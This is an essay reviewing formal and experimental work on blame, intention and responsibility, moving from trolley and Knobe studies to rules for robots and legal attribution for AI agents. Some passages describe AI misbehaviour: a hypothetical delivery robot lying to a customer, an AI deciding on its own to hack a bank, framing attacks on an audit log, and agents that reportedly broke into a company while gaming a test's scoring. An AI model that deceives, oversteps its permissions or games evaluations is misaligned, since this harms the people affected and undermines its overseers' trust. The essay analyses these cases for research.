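In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. He varied whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the welding will burn it, and whether it does. He wrote eight stories, each in eight versions. Volunteers on a website each read eight versions and answered one type of question on a seven-point scale, and 160 people answered each type. Cushman calculated how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained.

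| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on probabilities before the act, so if it matched people's judgments, the outcome would not affect them. The outcome had almost no effect on answers about wrongness and permissibility, but it did affect answers about blame. The measure is therefore closer to what people mean by "wrong" than to what they mean by "blame". It also leaves out desire, which affected all four judgments, though less than belief did.

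Beckers's definition includes the outcome, but it requires both causation and a suitable belief. Cushman's participants mostly added the factors together rather than requiring both. They gave a little blame to people who caused harm they had neither wanted nor expected, and belief affected their judgments as much when nobody was hurt as when somebody was.

In another experiment, the partner always got burned, but in half the stories she let go of Jenny's metal in time and then burned herself on a different piece. When Jenny had tried to burn her, people blamed Jenny less if the burn came from the other piece than if nobody got hurt. Their judgments of wrongness did not show this pattern.

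In Cushman's explanation, people make two assessments. In the first, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start from an act and examine the agent's state of mind. When the partner burns herself, people clear Jenny by the first assessment. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to trace, so they make only the second and condemn her. No definition discussed so far predicts this difference, because Jenny is equally blameworthy in both cases and, by Beckers's definition, is not responsible for a burn in either.

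The percentages apply only to these stories. If the possible outcomes had ranged from no injury to death, the outcome might have explained more of the variation. Kupfer et al. (2026) point out in *Mental states* that moral judgments also depend on the victim's state of mind, including whether the victim consented, which none of these stories varied.

There is also evidence that people assess causation and intention separately. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm done as a means more harshly than harm done as a side effect mainly because they see more intention in it, and that people judge killing more harshly than letting die mainly because they see killing as more of a cause of the death.

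### Inferring an intention from a choice

Cushman told the participants in his experiments what Jenny wanted, but people usually have to infer what someone wants from their actions. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how people make this inference and tests the model on trolley problems.

A forerunner of the 2018 definition of intention removes outcomes from the agent's decision problem and checks whether his best plan changes. He intends the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the plan. An observer doesn't know the agent's values, so the model starts with probabilities for them and updates these by Bayes' rule based on what he does.

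The model allows a small chance that the agent wants people dead. Otherwise, he values lives in proportion to their number, with some random variation. He may also follow a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

Suppose a man diverts the trolley away from one stranger and towards five. With the values that fitted the data best, the prior probability that he wants everyone to live is 0.81. If we take the random variation to be exponential, a man who wants this would still divert the trolley with probability 1/6, so the probability that he wants everyone to live and diverts it is 0.135. The probability that he wants the five dead and diverts it is 0.128. The observer should therefore assign a probability of 0.128/(0.128 + 0.135), or about 0.49, to his having acted to kill them.

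The model then predicts how many people will find the act permissible. It gives a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. The same calculation for three cases gives:

| Saved | Killed | Probability that he acted to kill | Predicted share who find it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| five strangers | one stranger | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| one stranger | five strangers | 0.49 | 0.22 |
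| his brother | five strangers | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The brother makes a large difference because he provides an innocent explanation. The observer becomes more confident that the man puts loved ones first (0.78, up from 0.55) and so has less reason to suspect that he wanted five people dead.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 11 versions of the problem, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. Participants read that a man called Hank had thrown the switch, then said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also rated whether he valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

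Participants found Hank's act more permissible when it saved more people or killed fewer. Killing the brother was less acceptable than killing a stranger, and saving him became less acceptable as the number of people sacrificed grew. In every version, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

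The fit is close, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the parameters that best matched the same answers. The experiment also tested only part of the definition. All 11 versions used an ordinary side track, where hitting the people on it does nothing to save anyone. The answers about intention could therefore vary only with what Hank seemed to want, and a model of his desires alone might have predicted them about as well.

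In the loop version, the model implies that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, because hitting him is a means and his death is a side effect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues collected no new data on this version. They relied on an earlier finding that people consider the action less permissible here than in the ordinary version, which fits the model if an intention to hit someone counts as an intention to harm.

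They also postponed a case that tests planning. A trolley is heading for one person, and an agent throws a switch that diverts it towards five, but a second switch further along can send it onto an empty track. The model implies that she intends to throw both switches and save everyone. They expected people to approve of her throwing the first switch for that reason.

### The chairman and the environment

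*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) reports a simpler experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the story, a company's vice-president tells its chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Half the participants read this version, and the other half read one in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

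Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, only 30 per cent said he did so intentionally.

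Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, both the harm and the help are side effects that the chairman doesn't intend. Ashton's definition of oblique intent counts both as intended, because the chairman was sure they would happen. Each definition matches most participants' judgments about one version but not the other.

Changing the reference set can't produce the asymmetry. The chairman's utility doesn't depend on the environment, so fixing what happens to the environment never makes any alternative better or worse for him. The minimality condition therefore removes the environment from what he intends, whatever the programme is compared with.

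We might instead replace his utilities with those of a decent person. Suppose the profit is worth 10, and the effect on the environment −20 if harmful and 20 if helpful. The harmful programme is worth −10, so doing nothing is already better, and under the definition he intends to affect nothing. The helpful programme is worth 30, and doing nothing is equally good only if both the profit and the help are guaranteed, so he intends both. This asymmetry is the reverse of the one in people's judgments.

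*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the explanations, divides them into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe himself suggested that the asymmetry comes from blame and praise. His participants gave average ratings of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. If moral considerations are part of our concept of intentional action, no definition that uses only the agent's beliefs and desires can match it.

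Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that people may say "intentionally" to convey that the chairman is to blame, without having a moral concept of intention. As Knobe observes, they dispute only what this use of the word shows, not the results.

*Norms and the Knobe effect* (Holton, 2011) offers a third explanation, based on norms. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who follows a norm does so intentionally only if the norm guides him. We could add this to the formal definitions by counting a side effect as intentional if it meets Ashton's test and also breaks a norm. The harm would then be intentional and the help would not. But someone has to supply the norms, and a court that used this definition to decide whether the chairman did wrong would be assuming part of the answer.

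Such a repair may be less necessary than the percentages suggest. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define which outcomes someone acts in order to bring about. Someone could consistently say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but didn't start the programme in order to harm it.

The definitions also come close to Knobe's ratings of blame and praise. If the harm was certain and avoidable, the chairman's blameworthiness for it is 1, or somewhat less if lost profit counts as a cost. His praiseworthiness for helping is 0, because praise, unlike blame, requires intention.

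### Blame in teams

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first experimental test of Chockler–Halpern responsibility in groups, reported in *Spreading the blame*. Participants played a counting game with three computer players and then assigned credit or blame for the team's result. Their ratings correlated strongly with 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the result depend on a given player. But because all the players had the same role, participants might have given similar ratings if they had simply divided the blame among everyone who failed, or blamed people less for failing at something that others had also failed at.

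In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) separated these explanations by giving the players different roles. Each team has four members, A, B, C and D, and wins only if C succeeds, D succeeds, and at least one of A and B succeeds. A therefore needs C and D, but B can take A's place. In every case A fails and the team loses. The table shows the average blame A received from 83 students in Jerusalem, on a seven-point scale, and from 61 students in London, on a scale from 0 to 10.

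| Who succeeds | Changes before A is decisive | Degree of responsibility | Jerusalem | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| only B | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| only C | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

People's judgments of blame depended a good deal on whether B or C was the one who succeeded, in the direction that Chockler and Halpern's definition predicts, so people were not only dividing blame among those who failed. People also blamed A when A's success would have changed nothing, so they were not using a simple but-for test.

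The definition matched other judgments less well. Under it, A should be blamed more when C succeeds than when everyone fails, but the difference was not significant in either experiment. When everyone fails, the definition gives all four players degree 1/3, but both groups of students blamed C and D more than A and B.

Zultan and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways a player could have become decisive. C would have been decisive if A and D had succeeded, or if B and D had. A would have been decisive in only one comparable way, if C and D had succeeded. Chockler and Halpern's definition counts the fewest changes needed to make a player decisive and ignores how many ways there are to do it.

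The older causal test, which Chockler and Halpern used, fits the students' judgments better than the modified HP definition does. Under the modified definition, A's failure is not even part of a cause of the loss when B succeeds, because we can't suppose that B failed. A's degree of responsibility would then be 0 instead of 1/4. The students blamed A less in this case than in any other, but still gave an average rating of 3.69 out of 10.

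Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, propose that when judging responsibility, people consider how close someone came to making a difference (pivotality) and how important that person seemed before anyone acted (criticality). A model that combines the two accounts for the earlier results and for a new experiment in which they varied both.

Criticality is another possible reason why C and D got more blame. Suppose each player has an even chance of success. If C succeeds instead of failing, the team's chance of winning rises from 0 to 0.375. If A does, it rises only from 0.125 to 0.25. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ would equal these differences, 0.375 for C and 0.125 for A, if the players could choose whether to succeed. Their measure might therefore help to explain judgments that Chockler and Halpern's measure gets wrong, even though people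 make those judgments after they know the result.

Neither measure includes skill. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado asked people to judge teams of darts players with different levels of skill, and found that both skill and performance affected how much responsibility people assigned to the players.

### Habits, knowledge and replacements

What someone can expect others to do depends on those people's habits. Kirfel and Lagnado studied cases where two people jointly cause an outcome, one by doing what he usually does and the other by doing something unusual. Participants saw the person who acted unusually as more of a cause, but this difference disappeared when he knew no more than the other person about what would follow.

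The definitions based on the agent's beliefs give the same pattern. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two people press a button, and one presses it on 90 per cent of days and the other on 10 per cent. If they know each other's habits, pressing the button raises the chance of an alarm by 0.9 for the one who rarely presses it, and by only 0.1 for the other. If neither knows the other's habits, there is no reason for their scores to differ. In Beckers's example of two snipers, either of whom could kill the victim alone, the reliable one is instead more responsible.

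Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg found that people hold a person more responsible for an outcome the harder it would have been to find someone else who would have produced it. This fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of Jones, whose blameworthiness falls as Black becomes more likely to succeed. It fits less well with Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility, which gives Suzy a responsibility of 1 for the broken bottle whether or not Billy is waiting with a rock.

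### When one of the agents is an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In their first study, a user asks the system to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack a bank. On scales from 0 to 100, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and gave the user 42 and 45.

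The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user told the AI to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he asked only for money, they rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made little further difference.

The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Another 160 people took part. The table compares their average blame ratings with those from the second study.

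| Role | Told to hack: human | Told to hack: AI | Told to get money: human | Told to get money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the instruction | 87 | 57 | 50 | 26 |
| hacks the bank | 87 | 47 | 94 | 74 |

In each role, people blamed a human at least 20 points more than an AI that did the same thing. Judgments of causation followed the same pattern.

But-for dependence can't explain these results. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI. Chockler and Halpern's definition assigns both a responsibility of 1, since the losses depend on each of them.

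Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition explains part of the pattern. A user who orders a hack knowingly makes it much more likely, while a user who only asks for money may never have thought of hacking. But the AI knows in both cases that it is hacking a bank. If it could have refused at no cost, the definition makes it equally blameworthy in both, yet people blamed it much less when the user had ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as less autonomous in that case, though they didn't measure this directly. For Beckers, a correctly running program has control in both cases.

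Some of the difference in how people judged humans and AI systems might come from assumptions about what each knew. Participants gave a human who was told to hack the bank a rating of 76 for being able to foresee the losses, but gave an AI in the same position 52. A definition that uses the agent's beliefs could reflect this without a special rule for machines. Swapping the human and AI roles may not account for the whole difference, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups of participants separately.

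The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when he had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This pattern falls between the results of two formal measures. If the losses depended on all three, Chockler and Halpern's degrees would stay at 1, while equal Shapley shares would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 for both the user and the AI.

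The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated his causal role at 25, compared with 51 when he made the same request of the same system described as a single agent. People's judgments, like the formal definitions, can apparently depend on how many parts the story is divided into.

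### What agreement would show

A definition could predict every answer in these experiments and still be a poor guide to who deserves blame. Knobe warned that ordinary usage is not the final authority on what counts as intentional, and Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive rather than normative.

People blame Jenny less for trying to burn her partner if the partner later picks up another piece of hot metal, so a definition that matches their judgments would have to reduce her blame too. It is hard to see why the partner's later action should count in her favour. A lawyer trying to predict a jury's verdict would want a model that includes this effect, but a judge instructing the jury might want to warn them against it.

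## Using the definitions to guide and to judge machines

Before a robot can use any of these definitions to choose its actions, its designer needs a rule for turning the results into decisions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on blameworthiness, but they don't say what an agent should do with the score. Under one simple rule, the robot takes the cheapest option whose blameworthiness doesn't exceed a fixed limit.

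### A delivery robot with a limit on blame

In this invented example, a delivery robot's blameworthiness for injuring someone must not exceed 0.005. The robot can take a fast route, take a slow route or stay put. Staying put carries a high penalty because the customer doesn't get her parcel.

| Option | Chance of injury | Cost | Score, N = 100 | Score, N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast route | 0.05 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.0455 |
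| slow route | 0.01 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0092 |
| stay put | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

With N = 100, the fast route scores 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, because the slow route would have removed most of the risk for little extra cost. The slow route scores 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, because the only safer alternative has a high cost. The robot therefore takes the slow route. With N = 1000, the cost of a failed delivery barely reduces the blame, so the slow route scores 0.0092 and the robot stays put. The change comes at N = 160, so the robot makes the delivery if its designer picks 150 but not if the designer picks 170.

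If there is only one kind of harm to avoid, the rule always permits something, because the safest option scores 0. But with two kinds of harm, it may permit nothing. In the trolley problem, if we ignore costs, a robot that pulls the lever scores 1 for the one death, and a robot that doesn't scores 1 for the five. The designer could instead apply the limit to "more than one person dies". The robot would then pull the lever, but only because the designer had already decided that it should.

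The limit also applies to each trip separately, so it does not account for repetition. A robot that takes the slow route 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of injuring at least one person if the risks are independent, even though every trip is within the limit. If we treat the 300 trips as a single choice and multiply N by 300 as well, always taking the slow route scores at least 0.19. A designer should therefore score the robot's policy, not only each trip.

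### Learning the numbers from data

Hammond and Belle's 2018 program learns the probabilities and costs from records of past decisions. They trained it on 100,000 synthetic records of lung-cancer diagnosis, 7,446 records from a game in which people assigned tasks to virtual workers, and 360 answers to trolley problems.

The blame scores mostly rise and fall as expected. When the chance that the agent's family is on the side track rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for flipping the switch and killing them rises from 0.264 to 0.554. In the cancer data, relying on a CT scan alone gets a higher blame score for the wrong treatment than relying on a more accurate surgical test. Hammond and Belle compared these scores only with their own expectations, since they had not surveyed people's judgments of blame.

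The learned utilities are less reliable. When nobody supplies a utility function, the program assumes that people choose options in proportion to their expected utility. Hammond and Belle could check this assumption in the task game because players reported how happy the results made them. They found no obvious positive correlation between how often players used a strategy and how happy it made them. They suggest that the players may not have played enough rounds to learn which strategies worked, or may have misreported their strategies. Either explanation is possible, but a robot that learned its utilities from human drivers would face the same problem, because it would treat habitual speeding as evidence that going slowly has very low utility.

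### Staying ignorant

A robot that uses its own probabilities can meet the limit because it lacks information. Suppose it hasn't checked a map of school crossings and estimates the chance of injury at 0.012 on the fast route and 0.01 on the slow one. With N = 100, the fast route now scores 0.0018, so the robot takes it, although the real risk is still 0.05.

We can repair this as we did for the doctor who didn't read the literature, by using the probabilities the robot should have had. Designers can also apply the limit to the decision not to look. If checking the map has a cost of 1 and would lead the robot to take the slow route, then not checking scores 0.04 × 0.89 = 0.0356 by the designer's figures, well over the limit. This repair is more reliable for a robot than for the doctor, because a designer can tell the robot in advance that the map matters.

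Training can bring the problem back if it penalises a robot for high scores that the robot's own predictions determine, because the robot can then reduce the penalty by predicting fewer injuries. Its designers could prevent this by training the part that predicts injuries separately, for accuracy alone, and keeping the penalty from changing it.

### Causing harm as a side effect

Another possible rule is that a robot must never intend harm. This rule allows the fast route at any level of risk, because injuring pedestrians does not help deliver the parcel and is therefore a side effect. The injuries would still be a side effect if the robot drove through a crowded market and was certain to hit someone.

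Oblique intent covers almost certain side effects, so adding it would forbid the drive through the market. It would still allow an action with a 0.05 chance of injury, so the designer also needs a limit on blameworthiness.

The doctrine of double effect is another possible repair, since it also requires the good results to outweigh the bad. Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel built a version of the doctrine into HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots that they described in 2017. The modeller lists the consequences of each act, marks which are good, bad or intended, and writes equations linking them. HERA then uses a but-for test, which treats a bad consequence as a means to a good one if preventing the bad one would also prevent the good one.

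In the ordinary trolley problem, preventing the death on the side track would still leave the five alive, so the death isn't a means to saving them. In the loop version, if the man's death stops the trolley in the model, preventing it would kill the five, and HERA forbids pulling the lever. If the model has a separate variable for the collision, the death isn't a means, and HERA forbids pulling the lever only if the modeller has listed being hit by a trolley as bad.

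A but-for test also fails when there is a backup, as it did with Suzy and Billy. Suppose an emergency brake would have stopped the trolley if the man hadn't. Preventing the collision would then still leave the five alive, so the test classifies the collision as a side effect, even though it actually stopped the trolley. The modified HP definition would avoid this by holding the brake at its actual setting. By 2020, Lindner, Nebel and Robert Mattmüller had extended the approach from single acts to plans with several steps.

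### Removing the reason to do harm

Designers can also try to give a system no reason to seek a harm. Some of this work concerns deception, which *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and other colleagues, defines partly in terms of intention. Roughly, a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes her to believe something false that the system doesn't believe.

Suppose the delivery robot is late, and a complaint would lower its utility by 5. If it tells the customer the truth, she will complain. If it says that it is around the corner, she won't. The robot lies, and it intends her to believe the lie, because it would have no reason to lie if she were going to believe it was around the corner anyway. A robot that wrongly believed it was around the corner would mislead her without deceiving her.

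Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had proposed a way to remove such motives in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer picks something the system shouldn't manipulate, here the customer's beliefs, and calculates the reward as if the system had left it alone. The robot's reward then depends on whether she would have complained after an honest message. It loses 5 whatever it says, so it gains nothing by lying. Ward and his colleagues used this kind of objective to reduce deception in experiments with reinforcement-learning agents and language models. He and another group published the more general definition of intention the following year.

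A path-specific objective removes a reason to mislead the customer without adding a reason to be honest. If the false message is shorter and brevity is worth 0.1 to the robot, it will still send the false message, with her false belief as a side effect. The robot isn't deceiving her by the 2023 definition, but she is just as badly informed. The method therefore works best for things that are unlikely to be harmed unless a system is trying to change them.

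### Leaving the harm to others

A designer might instead require the robot to avoid any risk of being responsible for an injury. Under Beckers's definition, which ignores costs, this requirement keeps the robot at the depot, because staying there is the only option with no chance of injury.

Now suppose that if the robot stays put, the customer drives to the depot herself, with a 0.02 chance of injuring someone. In Beckers's translation of Braham and van Hees's account of responsibility, an agent should choose the option least likely to cause the injury directly. The robot therefore stays put, because the customer would be the direct cause of any injury on her trip. It avoids responsibility but exposes pedestrians to twice the risk of the slow route, which has a 0.01 chance of injury. Beckers's own definition gives priority to the probability of the outcome, so the slow route is the only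 option that can never make the robot responsible.

The limit on blameworthiness also gives a better answer once the model includes the customer's trip. Staying put now scores 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, with no reduction for cost because the slow route has a lower cost, so the limit rules out staying put. The slow route scores 0, and the robot takes it whatever N is. But if the designer describes the outcome as "the robot injures someone" instead of "someone is injured", the customer's trip no longer affects the calculation, and the robot can again stay put.

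Robots in a fleet can leave harm to others in another way. If ten robots park in front of a fire exit, each certain that the others will block it anyway, each scores 0 for blameworthiness. As with the fishermen, we can treat the robots as one agent, which is easier to justify if a single operator controls them all.

### A record that can be replayed

After machines have done harm, an investigator can sometimes run them again to find out what would have happened otherwise. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system for dividing responsibility among several AI agents, robots and human supervisors. The system re-runs the incident with a command removed, whereas Hammond and Belle learn probabilities from records.

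Each participant signs its messages, cites the messages it is acting on and states what effect it intends to produce. Audita seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident, it works in stages:

1. It discards every command whose effect never reached the accident, such as an order to a machine that was locked.
2. It looks for causes among the remaining commands and failures to act, using the modified HP definition.
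3. It gives each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of other variables held fixed.
4. It re-runs the incident without the cause to check that the risk of the accident falls.
5. It reports separately whether each participant had a duty, breached it and made a difference to the outcome.

In an invented example, two robots each receive a command sufficient to injure a worker, and a supervisor should have stopped both but didn't. The two commands are jointly a cause, so each sender has degree 1/2. The supervisor's failure is a cause by itself, so the supervisor has degree 1. If the senders followed their instructions and the supervisor didn't, only the supervisor is culpable under Audita. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, Audita could therefore treat Tom's bodyguard differently from Bob.

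This formula's degrees don't always match Chockler and Halpern's. For Suzy's throw with Billy waiting, their definition gives 1, but this formula gives 1/2 because it also counts Billy's inaction, the variable we hold fixed. The two don't differ in this way in Du and Chen's tests, where removing one harmful command never triggers another.

### How well Audita works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. In each group, one model planned, three solved the problem, one combined the answers and one checked the result. They measured how far the degrees of responsibility assigned by each method were from the correct ones. A language model acting as a judge had an average error of 0.589, a method based on the Shapley value had 0.223, and Audita had 0.159 without access to the correct answers to the problems. Removing Audita's rules about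 duty raised its error to 0.408.

They also built over 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures based on public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility exactly right in every incident that ended in harm. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

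These figures measure agreement with Chockler–Halpern degrees adjusted for duty, which is what Audita calculates. A judge that names one culprit is therefore bound to score badly when that definition divides responsibility between two. The results show that Audita computes its definition accurately under test conditions, but not that the definition divides responsibility fairly. The accidents without a culprit are better evidence against the judges, because naming someone in those cases is a mistake by almost any definition. With the smallest language model, the Shapley method had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 to 0.111.

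Verdicts depend on the record of messages as well as on the formula. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, the forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials, but they had no effect in the signed record. A malicious agent can also make an innocent participant a cause without forging anything, by adopting the policy of sending a harmful command whenever it receives a certain harmless message. The harmless message is then a but-for cause of the accident, and its sender's degree of responsibility rises to 1. Du and Chen tried such attacks in 600 incidents, and every one made the innocent sender a cause. Audita never classified that sender as culpable, because it requires a breach of duty by the accused.

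This protection holds only if the machines can repeat a run exactly, all communication goes through the record, and nobody steals a signing key. If a company runs its models in a way that isn't exactly repeatable, the replay gives only statistical evidence. When agents did 31 per cent of their coordinating outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still assigned no blame wrongly. On 184 ordinary logs that couldn't be replayed, a reduced version of Audita did no better than the language-model judges. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots, and it doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually without a definite event.

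Audita also doesn't assess intention. A model that breaks a rule to cause an accident gets the same result as one that breaks it through incompetence.

### Whose intention the law should look for

Investigators already ascribe intentions to AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test was scored, not by stealing the answers. Courts and legislators have to decide what legal consequences such a finding should have.

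Gervais and Nay propose that courts sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a person. They separate legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns conduct and intent to someone. Courts already attribute conduct and intent to companies, which have no minds. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a US appeals court attributed an algorithm's choice of videos to the company by treating it as the platform's own expression.

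They suggest that courts weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the company has deployed it. To test persistence, they asked an AI agent 50 times to build a web server and introduced failures such as missing files and permission errors. The agent never switched to a different goal. It completed the task most often under the harshest conditions, which forced it to change its whole approach.

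The experiment is reasonable evidence that the agent was trying to build a server, as its instructions required. The harder legal cases concern outcomes that nobody requested, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot. We would have to guarantee that dependence and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes to find out whether the chatbot intends it. We also can't use persistence to tell a means from a side effect, since an agent that keeps working towards a goal may keep producing the same side effects.

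Some of the factors, such as whether engineers can explain the system or whether children use it, have no bearing on what the system aims to do. A court using these factors could therefore call a harm intentional when Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would call it a side effect. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system might meet the standard for intent in tort law but not in criminal law. For criminal cases, they prefer to ask whether a person recklessly created a danger by deploying it. This has the advantage of keeping responsibility with someone a court can punish or fine, but it would be clearer to give risk or reliance as the reason for liability than the machine's intent.

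Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks instead for the intentions of the people behind the system. He starts with whoever chose its objective function, the quantity that training makes the system maximise or minimise, then considers its trainers, its deployers, its users, and those who should have monitored it afterwards. For each, a court would ask whether the relevant decision was theirs, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how large their share of the responsibility should be.

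One of his examples is a healthcare algorithm that decided which patients would get extra care. Its designers chose to have it predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. As a result, it gave sicker Black patients less access to care than white patients, which could have happened without anyone wanting it.

Hilbert argues that the chain of human intention never breaks, because no existing system can replace its objectives with ones that don't derive from people. Even if that is right, people can intend the objective without intending the harm. By the causal definitions, the designers of the healthcare algorithm intended to predict costs, and the unequal treatment was a side effect. Hilbert grades responsibility by what people knew or should have known, so his scheme depends mostly on foreseeability. That brings it close to degree of blameworthiness, which here would involve comparing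 predicting costs with predicting health needs and considering how much more the better design would have cost. A similar test in American product-liability law is whether there was a reasonable alternative design.

The same method can be applied to the designer who chose the delivery robot's N. If the robot injures someone on the slow route, it has followed its rule, but the designer decided that a 0.01 chance of injury was acceptable for the sake of a delivery. To score that decision, a court also needs a value of N, and it can't simply use the designer's.

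### Who chooses the model and its probabilities

Whoever builds the model therefore has much influence over the result. Du and Chen measured some of this influence by keeping the causal facts fixed and changing only the standard for a breach of duty. The findings about who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Du and Chen conclude that the standard should always be reported with the verdict.

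A manufacturer could also register its model's variables, costs and value of N with a regulator before any accident, so that it could not adjust them afterwards to suit what happened. It should report ranges as well as single scores. A regulator learns more from "the slow route is within the limit for any N up to 160" than from "the slow route scores 0.002", because the first shows how much the result depends on the value of N, which is a moral choice.

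Probabilities are harder for an outsider to check, since the manufacturer has most of the data. Hilbert recommends that when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, the law should presume that its design was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The company would then have to produce and defend its own estimates. He also suggests pooled funds, like the American one for vaccine injuries, for cases where nobody can establish how much each company contributed to the harm.

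### The cost of computing an answer

Some of these quantities are much harder to compute than others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that a degree of blameworthiness can be computed in time polynomial in the number of model–context pairs and available acts, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of those numbers. But the number of pairs can itself be very large. Twenty yes-or-no background variables give over a million contexts, and each additional variable doubles the number.

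Hammond and Belle reduce the computation by specifying in their program which combinations of variable values are impossible. The trolley model has 23 yes-or-no variables and so over eight million combinations, but only 180 are possible. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Deciding whether an act is part of a cause is harder. It is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, so it is as hard as any problem at that level. A program has to search for a set of variables that passes the test and then confirm that no smaller set does, and each step can involve a huge number of possibilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is equally hard, because it too requires finding a smallest set.

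A robot in traffic can therefore compute its blameworthiness from a small model, while a court can spend longer on causation. But the number of possible causes a court can consider is still limited. Audita can handle about eight in a second, and each additional one doubles the time, so 20 would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. Hilbert mentions an AI agent that broke into another company's systems over four and a half days, leaving roughly 17,600 recorded actions. An investigator would have to choose at most a few dozen of them before computing anything, and any action left out could never be identified as a cause.
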